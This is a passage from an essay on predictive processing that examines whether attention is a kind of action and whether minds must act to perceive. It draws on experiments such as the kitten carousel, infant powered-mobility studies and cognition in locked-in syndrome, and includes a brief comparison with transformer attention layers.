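Precision also affects how fast a belief changes. Suppose the belief starts at 20 and moves at a rate proportional to the weighted errors. With a precision of 9, it reaches 18 in less than a third of the time it takes with a precision of 3. With a precision of 1/3, it stops at 19 unless something raises the precision.

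Feldman and Friston used this to simulate an experiment by the psychologist Michael Posner. An arrow points to one side of a screen, and a target then appears, usually on that side. People respond faster when the target appears where the arrow pointed. In the simulation, the arrow raises the precision that the system expects on the side it points to. A target on that side changes the system's beliefs faster than a target on the other side, whose prediction errors carry little weight until the system infers that the arrow was wrong and resets its precisions.

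*The functional anatomy of attention* (Brown and Friston, 2013) reports that the simulation reproduced both the delay and the electrical responses that experimenters record from the scalp. After a misleading arrow, the early responses to the target are slightly weaker and a later one is stronger, which fits a system that is insensitive at first and then corrects itself. Feldman and Friston also simulated an attended and an unattended stimulus appearing together. The two competed, and the attended one had the advantage, without any mechanism added to produce this.

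Reproducing a familiar result is modest evidence, because many theories of attention allow for attended signals to be amplified. This theory differs in claiming that the amplification reflects an estimate of reliability. Brown and Friston tested part of the theory by recording the brain's magnetic fields while 14 people did Posner's task. They kept their eyes on a central cross, and the analysis left out every trial with a blink or an eye movement. Participants responded to targets on the left in 333 milliseconds on average after a correct arrow and 355 after a misleading one, with almost the same times on the right.

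Brown and Friston then fitted eight versions of one model of the visual system. The versions differed in where a misleading arrow could change the gain, which is the sensitivity of the cells that are supposed to signal prediction errors. From the comparison, they calculated that such changes in gain almost certainly contributed to the recorded responses. But all eight versions assumed a predictive-coding brain, and they were fitted to responses averaged over all 14 people. The experiment also could not separate the reliability of sensory information from the likelihood that the target would appear in a given place. About four in five of the arrows that pointed to one side were correct, so people could use an arrow to predict where the target would be, whether or not it also affected the precision they expected.

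### Metzinger's problem of mental action

Adams and colleagues propose that reflexes turn predictions into movement. Someone who adds 2 and 3 in their head, or tries to remember a holiday, has no limb to move and no sensory input to change by moving. Metzinger argues in *The Problem of Mental Action* that this makes it unclear whether predictive processing can accommodate mental action at all.

He answers that a mental action is the predictive control of effective connectivity, the influence one part of the brain has on another. The system predicts how changing that influence would affect its knowledge, and aims for the change that would improve it. The simplest case is voluntary attention, in which the system controls its expectations of precision. Hohwy had described attending as changing our relation to the world by turning up the gain on one region of space. Metzinger objects that the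 gain rises only for a region of the brain's own model. People can attend to the images that come before sleep even after sleep has paralysed the body, and lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, can attend to things in the dream.

Metzinger does not count every such change as an action. For him, an action involves a conscious goal, and the person can stop it. Mind wandering has neither feature, so he classes it as mental behaviour. He compares people to sleepwalkers who occasionally wake up and take control of a thought already under way, and he thinks they have this control for only about a third of their conscious lives. He also proposes that a mental action comes with a conscious model of oneself as someone who knows things and can find out more, but he leaves open whether this model contributes to the action. He concludes that predictive processing does not yet have a satisfying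 account of mental action.

One of his worries shows why adjusting precision cannot always be an action. On the usual account, reaching for a cup requires the brain to lower the precision of the evidence that the arm is still. If lowering precision were itself an action, and every action began with a shift of precision, each shift would need an earlier one to start it, without end. At least some changes of precision are therefore not actions. Others could still be actions, but something besides the change of precision would have to make them so.

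### Choosing a precision

One candidate for the missing feature is choice between alternatives. Pezzulo (2018), in *The Problem of Mental Action*, a commentary with the same title as Metzinger's paper, imagines someone leaving a rented flat who has to lock the keys inside. They can shut the door at once, first go through their luggage in their head, or walk through all the rooms. The mental check is quicker than the walk but more likely to miss something. Pezzulo suggests that one calculation could compare all three options, because active inference already scores courses of action by what they achieve and what the agent would learn from them. To make the comparison, the agent would need a model of its own beliefs, including how a mental check would change them.

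Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action*, built a formal model in which shifting attention is a kind of action. In active inference, a policy is a course of action that the system can select. In most simulations, a policy changes something in the world, such as where the agent is. In this model, it changes the agent's own attentional state, which sets the precision of perception at the level below. A further level represents meta-awareness, the capacity to notice explicitly what is currently in one's consciousness, and governs how clearly the agent registers whether its attention has drifted.

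A cold-room system with two attentional settings can illustrate the idea. Attending to the thermometer gives its readings a precision of 9, and not attending gives them a precision of 1/3. For bell-shaped uncertainties, the information that the system expects from its next reading is

½ log₂(1 + π)

where π is the precision of the thermometer and 1 is the precision of the original expectation. This comes to 1.66 bits with attention and 0.21 without. A system that has no preference about the outcome selects the attentive setting for the same reason that the watcher of the two lamps crossed the street to press the switch. If attending to the thermometer meant missing a knock at the door, the system would have to weigh one against the other.

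Sandved-Smith and colleagues simulated an agent that had to keep its attention on one object. According to the review *Metacognitive Feelings*, the agent cycled between mind wandering and renewed focus, much as meditators describe, and the researchers offered this as a proof of concept. The simulation shows that the mathematics of choosing a movement also works for choosing a precision. It is weaker evidence about people, since a much simpler mechanism that compares no alternatives can produce similar cycles. In *Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering*, a neural network has a single parameter that sets how strongly its own expectations outweigh its input. When its recent errors are small, the parameter tends to jump to a high value and the network drifts into patterns it has already learned. When they are large, the parameter tends to drop and the input regains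 its influence.

Also, in both models, nothing selects the precision at the top level. In *Deep computational neurophenomenology*, Sandved-Smith, Bogotá and Hohwy describe generative models that can form beliefs about the parameters of their own modelling. Adding more levels of this kind would not change this, because there is no higher level to select the precision at the top.

### Estimating or doing

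One objection is that setting a precision is only more inference. Engineers track aircraft with Kalman filters, which weight each new measurement by its reliability, and we don't normally call a change in that weight an action. *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* makes the same comparison and describes the attentional gain on prediction errors as a direct consequence of optimal evidence accumulation. Feldman and Friston also define attention in terms of inferring precision. The network that Bogacz describes learns how variable its input is without acting.

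Some of Friston's later work separates two meanings of "attention". In *Working memory, attention, and salience in active inference*, Parr and Friston (2017) reserve "salience" for actions that would reduce uncertainty, such as looking somewhere informative, and "attention" for evidence or beliefs that are precise. On this usage, choosing where to look is an action and attending is not. But this distinction is hard to maintain because, as the review *Bayesian theories of consciousness* points out, a system that has to infer its precisions can also control them.

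A system that shifts attention may change only its estimate of a signal's precision, or it may change the precision itself. Suppose the thermometer's signal reaches the rest of the system along a noisy wire. The thermometer's error variance is 1/9 and the wire adds 2/9, so the total is 1/3, which gives the precision of 3 used so far. If the system doubles the signal before it enters the wire and halves it afterwards, the wire's contribution falls to a quarter of what it was. The total is then 1/6, so the actual precision rises to 6. Stronger amplification can bring it close to 9 but never beyond, because the thermometer's own error remains.

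A system might instead leave the signal alone and treat it as if its precision were 9. The average squared error of its beliefs would then be 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would get by using the correct precision of 3, and it would estimate that error to be only 0.10. If the amplifier doubled the signal, the actual error would be 0.14.

Changing an estimate of a signal's precision is inference, and the estimate can be wrong. Changing the signal's gain is more like action, since it makes something true that wasn't before. In Hohwy's theory the two go together, because expecting a signal to be precise raises its gain, which makes the signal less likely to get lost in the brain's background noise. The expectation then makes itself true, much as a prediction that the arm will move comes true when a reflex moves it. This changes the input to later stages of processing, while the input to the senses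 stays the same.

### Attention that does not follow precision

If attention were only an estimate of reliability, it would follow the evidence about reliability. Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole (2017), in *Attention in the predictive mind*, argue that it often does not. Their main example is an experiment published in 1975 by Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen, who used half-silvered mirrors to show people two overlapping films, one of a hand-clapping game and one of a ball game. People could follow either film and ignore the other, and could switch at will, but were bad at following both at once.

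The example shows why the theory needs precision. Someone following the hand game predicts it fairly well, so most of the prediction error comes from the ball game. If attention went to the largest errors, it would keep jumping to the film the person was ignoring. But precision does not explain the choice either, since the two films were equally clear and the viewers had no reason to expect one to be more reliable.

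Hohwy's self-fulfilling expectations do not remove the difficulty, because turning up the gain on either the ball game or the hand game would give the viewer a more precise signal from that game. Similarly, if the cold-room system had equally good thermometers in two rooms and could amplify only one, the expected information would be the same for both, and the system would have no basis for preferring either. Ransom and colleagues add that a shift of attention produces no feedback from the muscles, so the account of how predictions start a movement does not apply. They trace the trouble to the kinds of content the theory allows, which are hypotheses that can be probable or improbable, whereas "follow the ball game" is an instruction and has no probability.

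*Affect-biased attention and predictive processing* (Ransom, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2020) raises a related objection about fear and reward. A Doberman rushes at a fence, barking, and frightens a passer-by. From then on the passer-by glances at that fence every day, although the dog is seldom there. The signal from the fence is no more precise than the signal from the hedge next to it. Standard decision theory easily explains the glances, without referring to the reliability of the signal. If the dog is there one day in fifty, and being startled is a hundred times as bad as missing whatever else there is to see, then the expected loss from not glancing is twice the loss from glancing. The paper considers and rejects three attempts to account for emotion within predictive processing, including one by Seth.

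Data on eye movements support the role of value in attention. In the choice task reported in *Attention as foraging for information and value*, which items people looked at again depended on the numbers they had seen. Viewers would have a reason to treat high and low numbers differently if they were working out which option was better, but not if they only wanted to see the numbers clearly.

These objections work well against the claim that attention is nothing but expected precision, but less well against a theory that stores preferences separately from beliefs, as Junker and colleagues recommend. In such a theory, a viewer whom the experimenter has asked to follow the ball game prefers to know what happens in it, and the passer-by prefers not to be startled. The 2017 paper considers the version in which preferences are beliefs about what one will do, and replies that "attend to what you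 want" would be circular, because the theory was meant to explain wanting. That objection is fair against a theory meant to do without desires, but it doesn't apply to one that includes them. It is still hard to explain why someone switches between the films on a whim, though perhaps no harder than explaining why someone scratches their left ear and not their right.

The objections also weaken the idea that attention is only inference. There is little reason to call attention an action when it follows the evidence about reliability, as a Kalman filter does, but it looks much more like something people do when it follows instructions, fears or whims.

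Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole report that the philosopher Wayne Wu and the psychologist Alan Allport think attention is selective because an agent has to act on one thing at a time. If Wu and Allport are right, a system with no actions to perform would not need to select anything. Attention would then depend on action, but it would not have to be an action itself.

### What a motionless thinker gains

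If voluntary attention is a kind of action, then a person who lies completely still and follows a train of thought is acting. This makes the requirement that minds act much easier to meet. As with Robinson and colleagues' broad sense of "active inference", the claim that minds must act may even become impossible to refute, since it is hard to imagine a thinker who never attends to one thing more than another.

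But most of the arguments for the importance of action do not support this broader claim. Attending to scalding water does not cool it, and attending to one lamp does not reveal whether it controls the other. Shifts of attention can also lower surprise in an unhelpful way. If the cold-room system could choose how much precision to give the thermometer, and its only goal were to reduce the surprise of the reading of 16, it would set the precision to 1/15. Surprise would fall from 6 to about 1.7 on the scale used earlier, and the system would believe that the room was at 19.75 degrees. But it would have done this by ignoring the thermometer, and the pipes could still freeze.

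The claim that a mind must at least be able to direct its attention therefore needs a different reason. Metzinger offers one when he says that people do not count as rational individuals while they cannot control their own thoughts. That is a reasonable claim about rationality, and it implies nothing about limbs, metabolism or blood sugar. A passive learner, such as the cold-room system with an amplifier and no heater, might also meet the condition, since it could change its own processing without affecting its input.

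### Attention layers in transformers

Language models might seem to meet the condition automatically, because they are built from transformers, neural networks that contain "attention" layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), an attention layer gives a score to that token and to each one before it. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, and uses the weights to average the information that the tokens carry. Such a layer could calculate the cold-room estimate, which is also a weighted average. If the expectation of 20 has a score of 0 and the reading of 16 has a score of 1.1 (about the natural logarithm of 3), the weights are about ¼ and ¾, and the average is about 17.

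The layer would be weighting by precision if its scores were the logarithms of precisions, but nothing in its design ensures that they are. Training adjusts the scores in whatever way helps to predict the next token. A name earlier in a text may get a large weight because a later "she" refers to it, even though the name is no more reliable than the words around it. The weights also reflect only the relative sizes of precisions. Precisions of 1 and 3 give the same weights as precisions of 10 and 30, and so the same estimate of 17, but the estimate has a precision of 4 in the first case and 40 in the second. In predictive processing, precision also multiplies prediction errors, whereas these weights multiply information about the tokens themselves.

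Even an attention layer whose scores did track reliability would work like a Kalman filter, computing its weights from the input by a fixed rule. Unlike the agent modelled by Sandved-Smith and colleagues, it would not compare what would happen under different weights. A trained model might still have learned to estimate how reliable its sources are, or to control its internal states when asked. Finding out takes experiments on particular models, and having layers called "attention" is not evidence either way.

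## Experiments that separate one's own movement from its sensory effects

When an animal walks across a room, its legs move and its view changes, and it might learn to see from either one. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to show two animals the same changing view but let only one control it by moving. The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein did this with kittens in 1963, and people who argue that action is essential to perception have cited the result ever since.

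### The kitten carousel

Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day when they put them in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten walked, and a linkage carried the other along with it, so both saw much the same scene go past. The riding kitten could move its legs, but this did not change its position. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass-topped table with a solid-looking surface just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other. The kittens that had walked distinguished the shallow side from the apparent drop, but those that had ridden showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that self-produced movement is crucial for developing visual skills.

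*Rediscovering Richard Held* reports that Held and his team published 34 articles on related questions between 1955 and 1974. Held argued that in a stable environment each movement produces a characteristic change in what the eyes receive, so an animal can learn which change goes with which movement. The riding kitten received the changes without making the movements that normally produce them. In predictive processing terms, only the walking kitten could learn to predict how a step would change its view.

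In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether riding had just made kittens timid. Each kitten walked while one eye was open and rode while the other was open. The kittens later passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the other, whereas timid kittens would have failed with both.

The experiment still leaves open what the riding kittens lacked. Froese and Ortiz-Garin, whose own experiment appears below, report the philosopher Jesse Prinz's objection that both kittens may have had the same visual experiences. The riding kitten may have seen the drop but never learned which movements suit it. The 1970 result also fits this explanation, because a kitten could learn to connect one eye to its legs and not the other. A stepping test cannot easily distinguish an animal that does not see depth from one that does not know how to respond to it.

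### Toy cars in place of walking

In 1988 Richard Walk and two colleagues suggested that the riding kittens had paid less attention. They tested this with two new groups. One group sat in stationary carts and watched toy cars race round a track. The other could drive their carts forward by lifting their heads to close a switch. Neither group could walk, but both learned to distinguish the two sides of the cliff. Kittens that received similar amounts of light but had nothing to hold their attention did not.

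The toy-car group is stronger evidence against Held and Hein than the head-lifting group, because the head-lifting kittens controlled their own travel. If the toy-car result is right, kittens can learn to respond to depth without moving themselves from place to place, and the conclusion that they must walk is false.

Some kind of action may still have been necessary. The kittens that watched the cars could move their heads freely and often did, and moving one's head makes near things shift more than far things, which is good evidence about depth. Walk and his colleagues attributed the result to attention, but *Rediscovering Richard Held* points out that attention is hard to separate from these movements, since the kittens would probably have lost interest if they could not have followed the cars with their heads and eyes. The toy cars replaced one kind of action with another if attention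 is a covert action, as some of the theorists discussed earlier believe, and replaced action with something else if it isn't. The experiment gives no reason to prefer either description.

### Prisms and wheelchairs

Held also studied adults, and in a 1958 experiment with Hein, people looked through a prism that shifted everything sideways and marked with a pencil where the corners of a square appeared to be. Between rounds of marking, they watched their hand through the prism while they moved it, an experimenter moved it, or it stayed still. Only those who moved the hand themselves learned to compensate for the shift. A 1961 experiment found the same difference between people who walked around wearing prisms and people who wore them while an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair.

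In 1964 Held and Mikaelian let the people in the wheelchair, who still did not adapt, drive it themselves and choose where and when to go. Held and Mikaelian concluded that the feedback has to come from the specific behaviour that needs correcting, which here was walking. So if controlling one's own movement matters, it matters in a narrow way, by giving the brain examples of what a particular command does.

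Other laboratories had trouble repeating these findings. *Rediscovering Richard Held* lists seven studies between 1964 and 1979 that found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and two more that found adaptation with no movement. Several critics explained these results by a conflict between the senses. Someone who looks at their hand through a prism sees it in one place and feels it in another, and the gap is the same whoever moves the hand.

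The cold-room system could do something similar if it had two thermometers and one began to read four degrees too high. The readings would keep disagreeing whether or not the system had a heater, and the system could learn to subtract four degrees from one of them. It would have to assume which thermometer was accurate, just as the brain has to decide whether to rely on the eye or the arm. This is ordinary perceptual inference from conflicting evidence, and it requires no action.

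By the late 1970s most researchers accepted that moving oneself helps people adapt to prisms but is not essential, which seems the fairest reading of the experiments. Some adult perception, though, does depend on whether people move themselves or are moved. In 2003 Wexler showed people patterns of moving dots that fit more than one three-dimensional scene. People saw the same pattern differently when they moved their own heads than when an experimenter moved them. The brain apparently uses its motor commands as evidence about which changes in the image come from its own movement and which come from the scene. A perceiver without motor commands would have to resolve the ambiguity some other way, if it could.

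### How passive is a passive subject?

Preventing a kitten from walking does not stop it from moving its eyes or shifting its attention, and every passive subject in these visual experiments could look around. Hein later proposed, in a progress report on kittens with an immobilised eye, that the development of all visually coordinated movement might depend on eye movements.

Attention is even harder to control. *Rediscovering Richard Held* describes an experiment in which blindfolded people learned to reach towards sounds. Some moved their own arm until they touched the source, while others had an experimenter move their arm in a sling. The first group became more precise. Some of the second group also improved, while others did not or began to respond strangely. Afterwards, one person in the second group said she had been practically asleep, and another said he had followed every movement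 of his arm very carefully. The researchers could not have seen this difference by watching them. The review therefore recommends separating three things that "active" can mean: starting a movement, controlling it as it goes, and monitoring it. In a passive condition, participants usually don't start the movement and may have little control over it, but how closely they monitor it is up to them.

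A newer version of the carousel has a different problem. In 2017 Attinger and colleagues put pairs of mice on large trackballs in front of screens, with their heads fixed. When one mouse walked, its scene moved in step with it, and the other mouse's ball and screen moved identically. The second mouse's visual cortex developed abnormally. But as Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) point out in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, the second mouse could still try to walk, and when it did, its movements had no regular relation to what it saw. It therefore lacked control and also received scrambled data, which alone would make a predictive system learn badly.

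Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to remove this confound by making two people undergo the same movements and sensations. In each of 35 pairs, the two people sat on opposite sides of a box, blindfolded and with noise in their headphones. Each held a device that converts distance into vibration, so it buzzes when it passes under an object. Both devices were attached to one sliding bar, but neither person knew they were connected. One person moved the bar for five seconds, passing two objects 5 and 8 centimetres wide, while the other let their hand move with it. Each then pressed a button to indicate which object was wider.

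| | Correct answers | Confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the bar | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Hand moved with the bar | 72.1% | 73.1% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Calculated from the published test, the margin of error on the first comparison is about 3.5 percentage points, so any advantage for the people who moved the bar is unlikely to exceed about two points.

This experiment separates control from sensation more cleanly than the others, but it tests a simple skill. Several people reported counting how long each buzz lasted and comparing the counts, which takes no sense of space. The people in control had to move at a steady speed in a straight line, so they had little chance to explore. They may also have had to divide their attention between moving and judging. The result counts against the idea that control always improves perception, but it is weak evidence about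 whether an infant could learn to perceive without control.

Suppose every animal that lacked control in Held's experiments had failed every test of vision for the rest of its life. That would establish a causal dependence, because the experimenter changed one thing during training and measured the result afterwards. *Rediscovering Richard Held* distinguishes two causal roles for movement. It might be contextual, which means that it only helps learning, or enabling, which means that learning cannot happen without it. Experiments like the carousel can distinguish these. But the passive animals would also fail if movement were constitutive of perceptual learning, so their failure cannot show whether movement is enabling or constitutive.

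Those who think action is constitutive of a predictive mind also argue that a learner needs an activity with its own standards of success to know what counts as a mistake. This would explain why learning needs a standard, but a predictor already has one because it can compare its prediction with the input it receives. The argument shows at most that learning to reach for things requires reaching for them.

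### Images that do not move

A well-known laboratory effect seems to show that people stop seeing when their eyes stop moving. Even when someone stares at a point, the eyes tremble and drift slightly, so the image keeps sliding across the retina. In the early 1950s, researchers in Britain and the United States cancelled this motion by attaching a small mirror to a contact lens, so that the image moved exactly with the eye. Within seconds the image faded, leaving a blank field. The shadows that the eye's blood vessels cast on the retina fade in the same way because they also move with the eye, so people normally never see them.

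The image also comes back if the experimenter makes it flicker or slides it across the retina while the person does nothing. Vision therefore needs a changing input, but the change doesn't have to come from the person's own action. In everyday life, small eye movements are the usual source of change. A person with immobile eyes could get it from watching a busy street.

Vision works this way because cells early in the visual system respond mostly to change. Suppose the cold room had a sensor that registered only changes in temperature. It would register nothing while the temperature was steady, but either turning on the heater or leaving the door open could make it respond.

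The effect is a little awkward for predictive processing, whether or not one thinks action is essential. If perception is the brain's best prediction, an input that never changes should be the easiest to predict, and the picture should remain visible. Without appealing to bodily movement, a theorist can answer that the cells' signal dies away, so the brain receives evidence that nothing is there, or that the brain expects the world to change and loses confidence in a hypothesis in which nothing does.

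### Infants who drive before they crawl

Researchers would not raise a child in a carousel, but they can give infants a way to move early. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) reviews this work. Mothers report that newly crawling infants will plunge off a bed, and that two to four weeks later they avoid the edge. Yet six-month-olds who cannot crawl already respond to depth. When an experimenter lowers them towards the shallow side of a visual cliff, they stretch out their arms to land. Over the deep side they do not, and they settle on it happily. So infants seem to perceive the drop before they can move about and become wary of it only later, as Prinz suspected of the kittens.

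Anderson and colleagues attribute the change to visual proprioception, the sense of one's own movement that comes from vision. It makes passengers in a stationary train feel that they are moving when the next train pulls away. To measure it, experimenters seat an infant in a small room, slide the side walls, and record how much the infant sways. *Locomotor Experience Affects Self and Emotion* (Uchiyama, Anderson and colleagues, 2008) reports a comparison in which infants who could not crawl were randomly assigned either to drive a motorised seat with a joystick or to a condition without movement. The infants who drove came to respond more to the moving walls.

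*The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights* repeated the random assignment and also tested the infants on a visual cliff. The drivers were warier than the controls, as measured by how much faster their hearts beat over the deep side than over the shallow side. Driving was linked to greater wariness only to the extent that it had made the infants more responsive to the moving walls. Random assignment makes this better evidence than comparing early and late crawlers, who may differ in other ways. But heart rate and avoidance are indirect measures of fear, and *Fear of Heights in Infants?* argues that infants avoid a drop because they perceive that they cannot climb down it, and that there is no compelling evidence that they are afraid.

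Unlike the carousel, the 2008 comparison used control infants who did not travel at all, so the drivers differed from them both in controlling their movement and in having a moving view. A comparison that matched the carousel would put a second infant in a seat that copied the driver's journey. Without one, the benefit could come from the moving view rather than from control.

Anderson and colleagues give a reason to take that possibility seriously. An infant carried in someone's arms may face in any direction, and often looks at nothing in particular, so moving forward produces no consistent pattern of visual motion. Once infants move themselves, their heads and eyes point ahead, and the pattern becomes regular. *Do Balance Demands Induce Shifts in Visual Proprioception in Crawling Infants?* speculates that repeated exposure to this regularity may sometimes be enough, though it adds that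 controlling the seat probably helps infants pay attention. Where exposure is enough, crawling provides better training data, which a passive learner could in principle also receive. A few infants become wary of heights before they can move about, so there is at least one other route to that wariness.

Infants with more crawling experience also tend to be better at finding hidden toys. At about eight months, infants often look for a toy where they last found it, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. In one study of eight-and-a-half-month-olds, 76% of those with at least nine weeks' experience of crawling or using a baby walker searched in the right place after a three-second delay, compared with 13% of those with none. Infants who crawled on their bellies did no better than those who could not crawl. They were acting, and probably working harder than the other infants, but Anderson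 and colleagues think the effort left them no attention for their surroundings.

In another study, an experimenter either carried the infant to the other side of the table or turned the table. Of the infants who crawled on hands and knees, 72% found the toy after being carried, compared with 25% of those who could not crawl. The groups did not differ when the table turned. Crawling seems to improve infants' predictions about the effects of their own movement, but not their predictions about moving objects or their grasp of objects in general.

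One study followed seven infants with spina bifida, a condition that delays crawling, until two months after they began to crawl, which they did at ages ranging from eight and a half to thirteen and a half months. They found the toy on 14% of trials before they began crawling and 64% after. The spread of ages makes maturation alone a less likely explanation, but whatever delayed the crawling may also have delayed the searching. *Powered Mobility Device Use and Developmental Change of Young Children* compared young children with or at risk of cerebral palsy who used a motorised device a lot with those who used it little. Children who used one device more also gained more in communication and movement, but this was not true of the other device, a modified ride-on car. These results also need caution, since children who were already progressing may have been keener to drive.

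### Choosing data and receiving it

Action may help a learner by letting them choose what to observe. Suppose a heater has an unmarked dial with 100 divisions and is equally likely to come on at any position. Someone who can turn the dial should try the middle, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. Eight tries narrow the range to 0.4 of a division. If the dial instead jumps to eight random positions, the remaining range is 20 divisions wide on average.

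Someone who only watches those eight tries can narrow the answer equally far, just as the watcher could by reading the resident's notes about the lamps. Psychologists ask whether real people, unlike ideal learners, gain anything more from making the choices themselves.

In *Is It Better to Select or to Receive?* (2014), Markant and Gureckis had people learn to sort simple figures, which varied in two features, into two categories. Some people chose which figure to learn about next, and each of them had a partner who saw the same figures in the same order without choosing. The choosers learned better than their partners when a single feature determined the category, but not when the category depended on a combination of both features.

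Markant and Gureckis attribute the advantage of choosing to the hypotheses people hold. People choose examples that test their current guess, and the same examples may be useless to a partner with a different guess. Someone who suspects the heater comes on at 80 learns little from watching a test at 30. An ideal learner would avoid this problem by keeping every hypothesis in mind at once. So the benefit of choosing seems to come from the limits of human memory and attention, and a learner without those limits might not need to choose.

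In a 2003 study of causal learning, Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues asked people to work out which of several imaginary aliens could read the minds of which others. People who only observed the aliens' thoughts did somewhat better than guessing, and they improved substantially once they could intervene. But intervening also gave them more informative data, as it did for the watcher who crossed the street to switch on a lamp, so the experiment shows that interventions help, but not that it matters who makes them.

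Lagnado and Sloman (2004) found that people who intervened chose the right causal model more often than observers, even after differences in information were ruled out. Lagnado and Sloman attributed the advantage to timing, since a change that comes straight after one's own intervention is probably its effect. An observer who sees when somebody else intervenes can use the same cue.

Sobel and Kushnir (2006) came closest to separating the choice from the act. In their experiments, people learned more from interventions they had devised than from watching another learner's or from carrying out interventions they had not chosen. People in the last group acted on the system and saw the results of their own actions, but they did not decide what to do. Watching was less of a disadvantage when the order of the other person's interventions made the reasoning behind them easier to follow.

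Active inference theorists often draw a stronger lesson. In *Active inference goes to school*, Di Paolo, White and colleagues hold that human learning essentially involves embodied interaction with material things, and they recommend classrooms that encourage it. That may be good advice for teaching children, but the experiments on choosing support a weaker claim, that it helps learners to choose what they observe. A person can do this by asking somebody else to turn the dial. A computer program can do it by requesting its next training example, and would then no longer be a passive learner, even without a body.

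## Thought in people who cannot move

If a mind has to act, losing the ability to act should destroy it or at least damage it. No drug or disease removes every kind of action and leaves everything else intact, but several remove much of a person's ability to act.

| | What the person can still move | How long it lasts | History of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake volunteers given a paralysing drug | No muscle under voluntary control | Until the drug wears off | A normal adult's |
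| Classic locked-in syndrome | Eyelids, and eyes up and down | Often years | Normal until the injury |
| Severe spinal muscular atrophy | Eyes, and often a little of the face or hands | From infancy | Eye movements and some weak limb movements |
| People born without arms | Everything else | From birth | Normal apart from the missing limbs |

In all four groups the senses still work and the heart and glands still regulate the body. Nothing suggests that these people cannot shift their attention, which some theorists count as covert action.

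### Total paralysis for a short time

In the 1940s surgeons began to use curare, a plant poison that stops nerves from activating muscles, to relax patients during operations. Doctors disagreed about whether it also dulled the mind. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith and three colleagues published an experiment on Smith himself. His colleagues gave him two and a half times the dose that stops a person breathing and ventilated him until it wore off. Afterwards he could report what had happened around him while he was paralysed, and recordings of his brain's electrical activity showed no significant change.

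The psychologist John Watson had argued that thinking consists largely of tiny movements in the muscles used for speech. If that were true, Smith would have stopped thinking when his throat stopped moving. Smith could give his full report only after he recovered, but he could not have correctly described what happened while he was paralyzed unless he had taken it in at the time.

*Visual experiences during paralysis* describes a more recent study of six volunteers who were awake and ventilated under cisatracurium, a modern muscle relaxant. While fully paralysed, they took part in a study of humour and then tried to move their eyes. The eye-movement task tested whether the intention to look somewhere contributes to the brain's model of the visual scene even when the eyes stay still. A paralysed person can still try to move because these drugs block the last step, between nerve and muscle,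 so the brain can go on preparing movements and sending signals that have no effect.

The same thing sometimes happens by accident, when a patient in surgery receives a muscle relaxant but too little anaesthetic. *Paralyzed while awake*, a newsletter article, quotes a physician who was awake during her own operation and felt the cool iodine on her abdomen. *Consciousness in the Locked-in Syndrome* (Gosseries, Bruno and colleagues, 2009) reports that, for patients, the worst part was anxiously wanting to move or speak while unable to, and that some develop post-traumatic stress disorder. These accounts rely on memories of a frightening event, so they are less reliable than a planned experiment. But unlike Smith, the patients had expected to be unconscious, so they were not reporting what they had expected to experience.

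### Years with only the eyes

Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem that cuts the pathways from the brain to the muscles of the limbs, face and throat. In the classic form, the person can still blink and move their eyes up and down. The French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby had such a stroke in 1995 and afterwards could move only his left eyelid. He composed a book in his head, passage by passage, and dictated it to an assistant who read out the alphabet until he blinked to choose a letter.

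Most standard tests of thinking require speech or hands. Gosseries and colleagues describe a set of tests adapted so that people could answer with their eyes. The tests covered attention, memory, language and the ability to plan and switch between tasks. Six patients took them three to six years after their injury. Forty healthy people of similar age and education also took them, answering with their eyes. The patients' scores did not differ significantly from the healthy group's. With only six patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate impairment, but not a severe general one.

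Most of the other evidence also suggests that thought survives long-term paralysis. One man performed normally on tests of language, calculation and spatial orientation after more than 12 years locked in. In a survey of 44 patients, who had been locked in for five years on average, all but two could follow a film on television. Another patient had problems with speed, planning and new learning six months after his stroke, but improved in most areas over the next two years. If his thinking had depended on continuing bodily movement, it should have got worse over that time.

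Patients also report a better quality of life than outsiders expect. Of 97 clinicians, 66% thought being locked in was worse than being in a vegetative or minimally conscious state. Seventeen patients who lived at home and communicated mainly with their eyes filled in a standard questionnaire. They all scored zero for physical activity, but their mental health ratings were not significantly lower than those of other French people their age. Eleven patients rated their well-being on a scale from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best, and their ratings were not significantly lower than those of 22 healthy people. In a survey of 54 patients, 33 had never had suicidal thoughts, 20 had them occasionally and one had them often.

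These figures probably make the condition look better than it is. Most come from patients registered with a French association that families and health workers contact, and many people with the syndrome die early without being registered. In the last survey, only 14 of the 54 patients still communicated with their eyes, while the others had recovered some head movement or speech. Still, the patients' answers show that things can go well or badly for them from their own point of view, and Kiverstein and colleagues regard this as the basis of meaning.

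People with classic locked-in syndrome can still act in many ways. Someone who can blink can answer questions and, with a camera that tracks the eyes, write emails or browse the web. Julia Tavalaro, an American patient, could do far less. She woke from a coma in a New York care home in the 1960s, and for about six years nobody noticed that she was conscious. She could move her eyes to choose what to look at, so she was not a passive learner. But nobody responded to her eye movements, and she had almost no influence on what happened around her. She later described those years in a memoir.

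### Recognizing actions one cannot perform

To test whether a history of acting matters, researchers have to study people who could never perform certain actions. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, if thinking about an action relies on simulating it with one's own motor system, people who have never been able to perform the action should do worse on tasks that involve it.

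One of the best-known theories of this kind is that we recognize other people's actions by covertly imitating their movements. It would suit predictive processing, because the predictions that move one's own arm could also help predict the movement of someone else's. In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested the theory on five people born with missing or severely shortened arms. They tested three more people in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023) and changed one of their conclusions as a result.

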